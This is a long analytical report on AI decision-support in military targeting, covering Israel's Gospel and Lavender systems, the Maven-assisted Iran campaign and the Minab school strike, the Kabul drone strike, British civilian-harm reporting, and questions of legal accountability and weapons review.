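Israel has publicly described one of its advisers, the Gospel, which mainly proposes buildings and other structures to attack. In November 2023 the Israeli military wrote on its website that the system uses AI to produce target recommendations quickly, and that an intelligence analyst compares each one with their own identification. By early that month, about four weeks into the war, the military said it had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza, or over 400 a day. Before the war, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that the machine produced 100 a day in the fighting of May 2021.

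The criticism comes from unnamed sources. A former intelligence officer told Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who writes for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the system had created a "mass assassination factory" in which quantity mattered more than quality. Abraham's sources also said that a target's file stated how many civilians an attack would probably kill. If so, the people approving these strikes saw an estimate of the civilian deaths and judged it acceptable.

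### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Lavender, which marks people rather than buildings, is much less well documented. Abraham described it in April 2024 from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the software learned the habits of known militants, such as sharing a chat group with another militant or changing phones often. It then scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Commanders chose the score above which a man became a target. At its peak the list held 37,000 names.

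About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. Commanders then allowed staff to adopt its lists without examining the raw data behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It told The Guardian, which published the officers' accounts on the same day, that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

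Part of that denial is hard to reconcile with an earlier lecture by a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In February 2023 he told a conference at Tel Aviv University that his staff had used machine learning in 2021 to find unknown Hamas members from known ones. He added that people, not the software, made the decisions. The claim about directives is easier to believe, but it doesn't contradict the officers, because an army can order its analysts to check each target and still give them only 20 seconds to do it.

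The sex check could catch some mistakes. The armed groups have hardly any women, so a woman's name or voice meant that the software had marked the wrong person. But the check would miss most of the mistakes that Abraham's sources described, because most of the people wrongly marked would be men. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, rescue workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

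The military also did not need to move so quickly. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At five minutes each, the work would take about 3,080 hours, which ten officers could finish in fewer than 40 eight-hour shifts each. Five minutes is enough time to open a file and check the evidence. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that an Israeli intelligence officer who did this found several people whose files contained only one piece of incriminating evidence, a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals". It turned out to be a list of about 1,000 students sitting exams.

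### What the 10 per cent leaves out

A 10 per cent error rate across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked as militants. That figure is rough because, according to the officers, commanders moved the cut-off score, and a lower cut-off brings in more names and more mistakes. It also depends on who counts as a militant. One source told Abraham that the data used to train the software had included civilian employees of the Hamas-run security ministry, so a checker using the same loose definition would have counted some of Lavender's mistakes as correct.

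The rate also excludes other people in the targeted building. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks commanders could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, and more than 100 to kill a senior commander. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted staff when a targeted man had gone home, where his family was likely to be with him.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an air force attacks 100 marked men, ten of whom are not militants, and each strike kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians, including the ten misidentified men and 500 bystanders. Perfect identification would cancel the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 lives, leaving 450 civilians dead. Limiting bystander deaths to one per strike would leave 110 civilians dead, even with the same faulty software. A reviewer who caught all of Lavender's mistakes would therefore have prevented only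 a small share of the civilian deaths.

Later reporting has strengthened the evidence about the rules more than about the software. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that on the first day of the war the Israeli military gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October and said it still complied with the law.

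The newspaper also found that officers often estimated the number of civilians from phone activity across a whole neighbourhood. In an example Abraham had given, if the military thought that half of a neighbourhood had left, the software would count a house that normally held ten people as holding five. A house where relatives had taken shelter might hold 20. An officer could therefore appear to obey the limit while exceeding it several times over.

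In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May, when the health ministry in Gaza had counted about 53,000 deaths. By those counts, roughly one in six of the dead would be a named fighter. Israel disputed the figures, and including unnamed fighters would raise the share. The database also doesn't show which strikes began with an AI recommendation, and Israel has published no audit that does.

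### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 in a month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

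The campaigns also involved language models. Vision of Humanity notes that Claude was part of Maven. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government said in a lawsuit in June that it had also used xAI's Grok model to enable strikes on Iran. Neither fact establishes that a language model chose a target.

One person approving 1,000 targets in a day, without a break, would have about 86 seconds for each. Critics have used sums like this to argue that nobody can have looked properly. Twenty people sharing the same work would have about 29 minutes for each target they reviewed.

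Staff had prepared many of the targets long before, so the sum doesn't measure how much review they received. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual process, based on former military leaders and people familiar with the campaign. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, keeps a list of targets in Iran built up over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Analysts may have spent days, spread over years, studying a missile base on that list.

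The first day may have been the best prepared. The other 12,000 or so targets of the first month averaged about 410 a day, which would give a single approver three and a half minutes for each instead of the first day's 86 seconds. But a force uses up its prepared targets and has to find new ones during the fighting. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was telling Washington that the list was mostly exhausted, according to Axios's sources, cited by O'Connor. Albergotti's sources say that AI mainly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. A slower week with many new targets could therefore involve less checking per target, and more dependence on software, than the first day.

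Even hours of careful preparation lose their value if the place later changes. For a fixed target, the age of the newest evidence the reviewer saw is more informative than how many seconds the approval took. On the first morning of the war, some of that evidence was about ten years out of date.

### The school at Minab

In the first hours of the campaign, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Parents were hurrying to the school to take their children home, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A few children in the prayer room survived, and rescuers pulled them from the rubble.

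The Minab prosecutor's final count, reported in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), is 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the dead pupils, 73 were boys, though many accounts call the school a girls' school. Iranian state media reported a different toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN's account on KEYT, a Californian television station.

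President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible for the strike on the school. A video showed a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base next to the school, and Iran has no Tomahawks. Israel's military said it knew of no Israeli operation in the area (Michigan Public, 2026). By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command had produced the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to a New York Times report in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

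The school stood on land that had once been part of the Iranian Revolutionary Guards' base. Satellite images from 2013 showed a single compound. By 2016 they showed a fence between the two parts and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. An image from 2018, eight years before the strike, showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, but the building stayed on the US target list.

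The table lists the chances to do so. It draws on unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN's sources as cited in The New Arab, and Albergotti's account of normal practice. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation.

| When | Chance to catch the mistake | What happened, according to the sources |
|---|---|---|
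| 2019 | An analyst noticed that the site had changed | The analyst recorded it in a tool with no link to the main database |
| Years before the war | Staff and lawyers examined the target list | The building stayed on it |
| Before the strike | Colleagues warned that old intelligence needed checking again | Staff went ahead for the sake of expediency |
| Before the strike | A civilian-harm specialist could have reviewed the site | None did, after the cuts to those teams |
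| Last 24 to 48 hours | Reviewers could ask software to compare old and new images | Nobody has said whether they asked |

An analyst spotted the change and recorded it in a 2019 note, but the people choosing targets had no way to see it. The main database, MIDB, was ageing, and its replacement, MARS, was late, according to The Decoder.

In early accounts, one person told The Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory, and another that an arms depot in the area was also a target. If either was right, staff may have recorded a military use for this building that it didn't have, as well as carrying over an old label for the base. Only the full inquiry can establish whether they did.

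### Did AI contribute?

Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they say failed to recognise changes in satellite images and missed public information or failed to enter it in the database. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Reuters. By the sources' account, AI would probably not have made the mistake and might have prevented it. GZERO Media similarly complains that people now blame AI when things go wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it.

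People who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the causes investigators found included flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. With Maven, staff did hours of work on target lists in minutes. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't.

These accounts differ less than their headlines suggest. Nobody has produced evidence that Maven invented the target or misread a picture of the school, and the wrong label had long been in the database. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a report by the German technology site heise, says that Maven apparently adopted the label. The alleged fault is that people failed to check carefully because they thought the software was checking something, as a crew relaxes when automation raises no alert.

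CNN's sources, however, say the targeting platform did carry alerts about old intelligence and that staff ignored them. Both accounts could be true if the platform marked a great many records as old without identifying those where something had changed, because a reviewer who sees the same warning on hundreds of records soon stops reading it. But if Maven displayed a clear warning on this record, most of the blame shifts from the software to the people who overrode it. The inquiry should have the screen records that would show which happened.

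The way people used the image-comparison software had a similar flaw. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally send a target for that check if they noticed an anomaly. But the check was most useful for finding changes they had missed. Running it on every fixed target before a strike would take computer time and produce false alarms, but it wouldn't require a reviewer to suspect a change first.

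Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That is a fair description of its duties if the contract divides the work that way. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The change suggests that such a check was feasible and that either nobody had asked for it or nobody had finished it, though it doesn't prove that the old version was defective.

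In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. It is plausible that he didn't know, because the military runs the model on secret networks. If Claude had summarised a file on the Minab base, even an accurate summary would have repeated the file's mistake.

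Central Command declined to say in March whether AI had a role, and the Pentagon has not publicly adopted the findings that Bloomberg's sources describe. The finding of "overreliance on AI" therefore rests on unnamed officials' account of an unpublished report. Their account is specific and comes from people close to the inquiry, but officials may also find it convenient to blame a machine for what a headquarters failed to check.

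### An inquiry without a published report

An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, July 2026). *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the preliminary assessment led to a formal investigation in March. Investigators interviewed service members and gave their findings to Central Command in April.

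In May Admiral Cooper called the investigation complex and promised to publish the results when it was finished. An official told CNN that it was delayed further because investigators needed to look deeper, as the failures went back years and involved several layers. That explanation fits what is known about the database, but it fits less well with CNN's finding that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the standard review of the intelligence itself. One official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation". Members of Congress, including the Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Jack Reed, demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

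Outside investigators published their findings first. In September the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The mission considered that the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database was worse than negligence. The State Department said the report was not credible.

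In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly complete for months. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished, and they had not been released by early December. Crews who use Maven every day, and other air forces that use similar software, still have no official explanation of what to check.

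### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body that holds hearings but doesn't write laws, took evidence on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses were worried both about weapons that attack by themselves and about AI shaping the decisions that lead to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for the final decision.

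Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said AI has cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. The person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge what the system recommends.

Her three conditions help to distinguish the two campaigns. If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender's reviewers had no time, and commanders had told them they didn't need to look at the underlying information. The reviewers of the Minab target may have had a day or two and the authority to object, but their screens did not show that the building was a school. A compulsory waiting period of the kind some American campaigners want would have forced reviewers in Gaza to look for longer, but at Minab it would have given them more time to look at the wrong record.

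Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is less willing to excuse the pace in Iran. He told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes will follow. He added that when a machine combines so much of the intelligence, a design flaw can have outsized effects. His second point is the stronger one for Minab, because a system that passes on old labels without a clear warning can cause errors at every target whose surroundings have changed, while a careless analyst gets a few targets wrong.

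### Which safeguard failed?

One way to separate the causes is to change them one at a time and ask whether the people would still have died.

In Gaza, better software or slower review would have spared some of the men whom Lavender wrongly marked, along with the families killed beside them. Neither would have helped the family of a real militant whom the air force bombed at home under a rule that accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths. The main failure was in the rules and the commanders' judgment of what was proportionate, and the second was a review too short to catch mistakes. The software made the rules far more deadly, because a high limit on civilian deaths does less harm when analysts can find only 50 targets a year.

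An accurate database would almost certainly have saved the school at Minab. Military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed it from the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. Attacking a working school was already forbidden, so no new rules of engagement were needed. Wes Bryant, formerly a senior targeting adviser at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards" in The Intercept (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the old intelligence as evidence that the military had not taken all feasible precautions. The data were wrong, and verification also failed because people approved the target without recent evidence.

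The effect of tempo is harder to judge, but it probably removed the last good chance to catch a mistake it hadn't caused. The order for a very large opening attack came in the last days of February, and analysts couldn't update every target entry before it began. If there had been 100 targets on the first day instead of 1,000, somebody might have looked up the site. But the wrong entry had survived for years of peace, when nobody was in a hurry, so a slower campaign could have struck the same building a week later.

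Both militaries also seem to have neglected the last step of the kill chain, assessing the result. Abraham's sources said that the Israeli military saved time by skipping the usual check on whom a strike had killed when the target was a junior militant. If so, nobody could tell whether Lavender's error rate stayed at 10 per cent after the first sample. In Iran, the Americans learned within days what had gone wrong at Minab, but they had no sizeable specialist team left to look for the same mistake elsewhere among 13,000 targets.

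Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, considers this a bigger risk than the choice between human and machine decisions. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths in past operations often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copies existing work can speed up such errors. Militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, he said, so they don't get them. A tool that searched the whole American target list for schools, clinics and new walls would have been easy to request in 2019, when an analyst had already found one.

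## Who answers when a strike goes wrong?

After a mistaken strike, the victims' government can bring a claim against the state that fired, prosecutors can charge a commander or an operator, and the military can discipline its own people. Victims can try to sue the company that made the equipment, or hope for a payment from the military. Each route requires different proof, as an invented case shows.

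A navy is fighting in a narrow strait. One night an AI adviser at its headquarters labels a radar contact as an enemy missile boat, with a confidence of 0.93. The contact is really a ferry whose transponder, the radio that broadcasts a ship's identity, has broken down. An officer looks at the screen for 40 seconds and approves an attack. An uncrewed aircraft flies to the position, finds a vessel and fires a missile, killing 30 passengers.

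### What each route has to prove

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, so the ferry's government wouldn't have to work out whether the officer, the adviser or the aircraft was at fault. It would still have to show that the attack broke a rule, most likely the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. If the ferry timetable was available at the next desk and nobody looked at it, the navy probably broke that rule. If the staff checked everything they reasonably could, the state might owe nothing, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the law.

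The families usually can't bring this claim themselves, and an international court can hear it only if both governments accept the court's authority. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

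A prosecutor would have to prove much more, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent and the officer believed that the ferry was a missile boat. Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Forty seconds of carelessness would probably not meet either standard. An operator who launched the aircraft on the officer's order would have an even stronger defence, because the order looked lawful.

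Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I set out this duty, and The Cove treats them as the legal basis for sharing accountability for strikes that AI recommended. However, a commander can be convicted on this basis only if a subordinate committed a crime. An officer's innocent mistake is not a crime, and AI advisers and drones cannot commit crimes.

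The American military can punish service members for neglecting a duty even if they meant no harm, and commanders can reprimand them or remove them from their posts on less evidence than a court would require. Such discipline is the most realistic way to hold the officer to account, but the chain of command that chose the adviser and set the pace of work also decides whether the officer was careless. In Britain, the senior AI officer that JSP 936 requires could have to explain why the navy adopted the software.

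If the families sued the adviser's maker, they would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the deaths, rather than the navy's data or the officer's haste. An American court might dismiss the suit before considering those questions. Relatives of people aboard the Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected the case, *Koohi v. United States*, because American law bars such claims when they arise from combat.

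The American military can make "ex gratia" payments to victims without proof of fault, but victims have no right to them. The payments express condolences or goodwill, but they don't admit wrongdoing and aren't meant to compensate for the loss, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*. The department found that three American air strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed 153 civilians, and judged a payment inappropriate in all three cases without giving reasons. That total uses the figures in the report's table. The report's text reverses the numbers of dead and injured for one of the strikes, which would make the total 132.

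The outcome of the ferry case would depend on what investigators found:

| What investigators find | Who could face consequences |
|---|---|
| The officer knew it was a ferry | The officer, for a war crime; the state |
| The officer skipped a check that orders required | The officer, through discipline; the state |
| A commander knew the adviser often mistook ferries for warships and kept using it | The commander, through discipline and perhaps prosecution; the state |
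| The maker hid bad test results | The maker, probably in a claim by the navy |
| Everyone took reasonable care | Possibly nobody, though the families may receive a payment |

### The responsibility gap

Even without AI, nobody may be to blame for an accident if everyone took reasonable care. Some philosophers argue that machines that learn make this problem much worse.

Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. Unlike a conventional machine, one that learns from experience keeps changing its behaviour, so its maker cannot predict it and its operator cannot fully control it. It makes no sense to blame the machine either. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

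Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, since they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't foresee every choice of a truly autonomous machine any more than parents can foresee everything a grown child will do. He also thinks it unfair to blame the commander, who sent the weapon into battle but didn't choose its targets. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so using such weapons would be wrong.

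Sparrow had in mind machines much more advanced than today's weapons. But his argument would apply fairly well if the navy had sent the aircraft to patrol the strait and attack any missile boat it found, and the aircraft's own software had mistaken the ferry for one. In that case, nobody would have chosen the ferry as a target.

An AI adviser can leave a smaller responsibility gap, in which a person made the decision but has a good excuse. Matthias requires knowledge as well as control for responsibility. In the original case, the officer chose the target and had control, since refusing would have stopped the attack, but may have had no way of knowing that the label was wrong.

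The officer could also take too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, similarly warn of cases where legal and moral responsibility don't coincide. They are particularly concerned about AI agents in battle management, whose interactions can produce behaviour that nobody programmed, including inaccurate targeting.

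People who doubt that there is a responsibility gap often argue that commanders answer for what they deploy. A dog owner who can't predict whom the dog will bite is still responsible for letting it loose. Likewise, a commander who sends out a weapon with a known error rate has knowingly put other people at risk. The argument also applies to AI advisers, because someone decided to install the software and to allow 40 seconds per target. It is persuasive if the commander knew the risk or should have found out about it, but it fails if the maker concealed the fault.

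The reply also leaves open what should happen when the risk was small and worth taking. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that the important question is whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, and that the public has a duty to regulate its design. On that view, a rare failure might be nobody's fault, but anyone who set the reliability standard too low would have to answer for it.

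States are responsible for what their forces do, whether a person or a machine picked the target and whatever anyone intended. This applies fully to strikes that an AI adviser recommended. But a claimant still has to show that the state broke a rule, and compensation from the state may not make the next commander more careful. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes a system, modelled on accident law, that would hold states accountable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. States could extend this system to attacks that an AI adviser recommended.

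Another reply is that the real obstacle to accountability is a lack of proof, or of the will to punish anyone. This explanation fits AI advisers especially well, because the military should know who approved the attack. If it is right, mistakes should often go unpunished even when people made every decision, which we can test against the record of remotely piloted drones.

### The Kabul strike

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Intelligence suggested that another attack would follow, involving a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August an American strike cell in Qatar followed one such car for about eight hours.

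The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* describes how the team mistook harmless events for evidence. Ahmadi stopped at a suspected Islamic State location, where the team saw someone hand over a computer bag like the one used in the airport bombing. He also loaded containers, which held drinking water. When he reached home, the Americans fired a Hellfire missile that killed him, two other men and seven children.

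The support teams operating the surveillance equipment could send the strike cell extra context only by text chat. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed the child at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

Some staff learned of possible civilian deaths about 20 minutes after the strike, and within three hours analysts believed it had killed three children, according to military documents described in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Central Command said publicly that day that it had no indication of civilian casualties, and on 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York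 Times identified Ahmadi.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises his findings. He found that the team had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat, and he found no violation of law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for an existing belief). He told reporters there had been an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

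Said left discipline to the chain of command. Euronews' *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021) reported that the Pentagon decided in December to discipline nobody. Its spokesman, John Kirby, said the failure wasn't the result of negligence, misconduct or poor leadership, according to Firstpost's *No US troops or officials to face disciplinary action*. Human Rights Watch (2021) urged Congress to consider reforming military justice and to ask why earlier reviews had changed so little. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Ahmadi's family, said staff "saw what they wanted to see".

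If Said was right about what the team believed, a war crimes conviction was never likely. The lack of any discipline is harder to defend, because negligence alone would have been grounds for it. Kirby may have been right that nobody was negligent, but the full report is classified, so outsiders can't tell who misread the evidence or who should have checked for children. When many people contribute to one large mistake, each person's share can also be too small to punish. An AI adviser would add a contributor that nobody can discipline.

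The Kabul strike was one of several deadly mistakes. The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 confidential American assessments of reported civilian casualties since 2014. In Ramadi, Iraq, observers saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" that turned out to be a child, who died in the strike. Neither that case nor the other deadly mistakes the newspaper listed with it led to a finding of wrongdoing.

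Militaries can still discipline people when a strike goes wrong. The American military punished at least 12 people after one of its aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, but brought no criminal charges, according to EA WorldView. Investigators had concluded that some of those involved broke the rules of engagement.

So people can escape accountability even when no autonomous machine is involved. This supports those who blame a lack of proof and will rather than technology, but it also weakens the governments' assurance that human approval of a strike means someone will answer for it.

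Payment has been slow too. The American government promised Ahmadi's family a condolence payment and a new home in the United States. Ghassim's *Kabul Drone Strike Survivors Give First Interview in the U.S.* reports that about three years after the strike, several relatives had moved there but had received no payment and relied on food stamps. Congress authorises $3 million a year for such payments, but the Pentagon told Ghassim that it had made only one since 2020.

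### Britain's one civilian

In Britain's air war against Islamic State, the main obstacle to accountability is proving civilian harm. The Ministry of Defence estimated that Royal Air Force strikes in Iraq and Syria killed 4,013 enemy fighters and one civilian between September 2014 and January 2019, according to Forces News' *'4,000 Enemy Fighters Killed' By RAF Air Strikes*. The civilian died in a Reaper drone strike in Syria in March 2018 (Information Commissioner's Office, 2022). In January 2026 this was still the only civilian death that Britain had accepted, according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’*.

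Independent estimates are much higher. The charity Action on Armed Violence linked nine British strikes to at least 26 civilian deaths, according to BBC News' *UK airstrikes on IS may have killed 26 civilians, charity says*, while Forces News' *No evidence to support charity's claim* gives the charity's figure as 29. Airwars' later investigation, *The hidden casualties of Britain's war* (2023), identified eight probably British strikes in which the American-led coalition accepts that at least 32 civilians died. The dead included Taiba Younis, a six-year-old girl in Mosul.

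The investigators compared records of 1,166 British weapon releases with the coalition's assessments, from which officials had removed the name of the country responsible. They found 41 possible matches and kept the eight with the best evidence. The coalition reported the deaths, but the investigators inferred from the matches that British strikes caused them. Three other cases, which Airwars took to the ministry in 2020, are harder to dismiss. Britain had confirmed carrying out those strikes, and the coalition said they had harmed civilians, but the ministry disagreed.

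The coalition's overall figures also suggest that a total of one civilian death is low. The coalition counted at least 1,257 civilian deaths in 33,921 strikes, or about one death for every 27 strikes. At that rate, 1,166 strikes would have killed about 43 civilians. The comparison is rough because one strike can involve several weapons, and British targeting rules may have been stricter.

The ministry says it examines all available evidence and has seen no sign of more civilian deaths. In June 2025 a minister told Parliament that officials assess every Royal Air Force mission for evidence of civilian casualties and that "all instances must be confirmed to Parliament" (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *Yemen*, 2025). That December a defence minister said an external review had found Britain's approach effective and lawful (UK Ministry of Defence, *Armed Conflict*, 2025).

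A summary of the review, published four months later, is less reassuring. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026) praises British efforts to prevent harm, including careful surveillance and cautious estimates of the danger to civilians, as "highly effective". But it acknowledges that the ministry keeps no central register of incidents or allegations, doesn't systematically record why it dismisses an allegation, and has no defined procedure for investigations.

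Britain's careful targeting probably saved lives, but a low casualty count is weak evidence of that when nobody keeps a register of alleged civilian harm. The Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights' *UK MoD review recommends strengthening procedures on civilian harm mitigation and response* (2026) argues that the lack of a single policy may put Britain in breach of its international commitments.

The ministry's standard of proof is also unclear. American assessors ask whether a strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians. The London Review of Books reported that a defence official, asked by a British tribunal what standard his own military used, didn't know. The tribunal was hearing an appeal by Airwars for the documents on the one admitted death. It let the ministry keep them secret, but the judges warned that the lack of a published procedure could undermine public confidence.

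According to Airwars' *Session on Wednesday November 29th vital for British military transparency*, the Netherlands released the coordinates of every Dutch strike in the campaign in 2023, which led to the discovery of another case of civilian harm and to a public prosecutor's inquiry. The Netherlands has also paid victims of its strikes millions in compensation. Britain has not publicly compensated any victim of its air strikes, and a 2021 law set a six-year limit on claims, which is too short for many families in Iraq and Syria.

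### Reviewing the software before a strike

A weapons review can provide some of the evidence investigators need, because it should record what a military knew about a system before using it. Under Article 36, military lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a lawful target and limit its effects. For software, the last answer depends on test results, such as how often the program mistakes a ferry for a warship. The lawyers can approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions.

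Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", which excludes software that only forecasts the weather. There is a good case for treating software that nominates targets as a means or method of warfare, because it changes how a force attacks, but governments haven't settled the point.

Australia's March 2026 policy on military AI requires Article 36 reviews, but legal scholars are still debating whether an AI adviser needs a new one when its maker updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. The Cove recommends that Australia publish a rule on which changes should require a new review. A practical rule would be to test every update on a fixed set of cases, including ferries with broken transponders. Lawyers would repeat the review if the results got worse, or if the navy wanted to use the adviser in different waters or against different targets.

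A legal review of an AI adviser can give investigators a standard to apply to a later strike, though it can't establish that the strike was lawful. If the lawyers had approved the adviser on condition that staff checked each contact against ferry timetables, an officer who skipped the check would find it much harder to blame the software.

### What an investigator would need

To reconstruct the ferry strike, an investigator would need at least:

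- the version of the adviser, its settings, and the date and test results of its last update
- the original sensor data, with every label the adviser gave the ferry and its confidence each time
- a recording of the officer's screen, including any warnings and any other evidence the officer opened
- the order as the aircraft received it, including any limits on time, area or target
- the aircraft's video, its link status and the choices its own software made
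- voice and chat messages, with the name of whoever held authority at each moment
- reports of harm after the strike, and who received them

Investigators who had the original data and the same version of the software could rerun the adviser to see whether it gave the same label and whether a working transponder would have changed it. A language model may answer differently each time, so the military would also have to save the answer the officer read.

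The Cove proposes that each unit keep a simpler record of the model, its confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about its training data. An operator would also read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one before approving the strike. That takes a few seconds and would make it harder to claim later that nobody mentioned a problem. However, tired people could end up reciting it without thinking.

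Someone outside the unit that carried out a strike should hold the records. After an American strike at Baghuz, in Syria, in 2019, an evaluator for the Pentagon's inspector general obtained video from several drones but couldn't find the footage from the one that had called in the attack, according to Just Security. The UK Ministry of Defence keeps strike data for long periods, but whether it uses the data to answer outside questions depends heavily on individual staff staying in their jobs.

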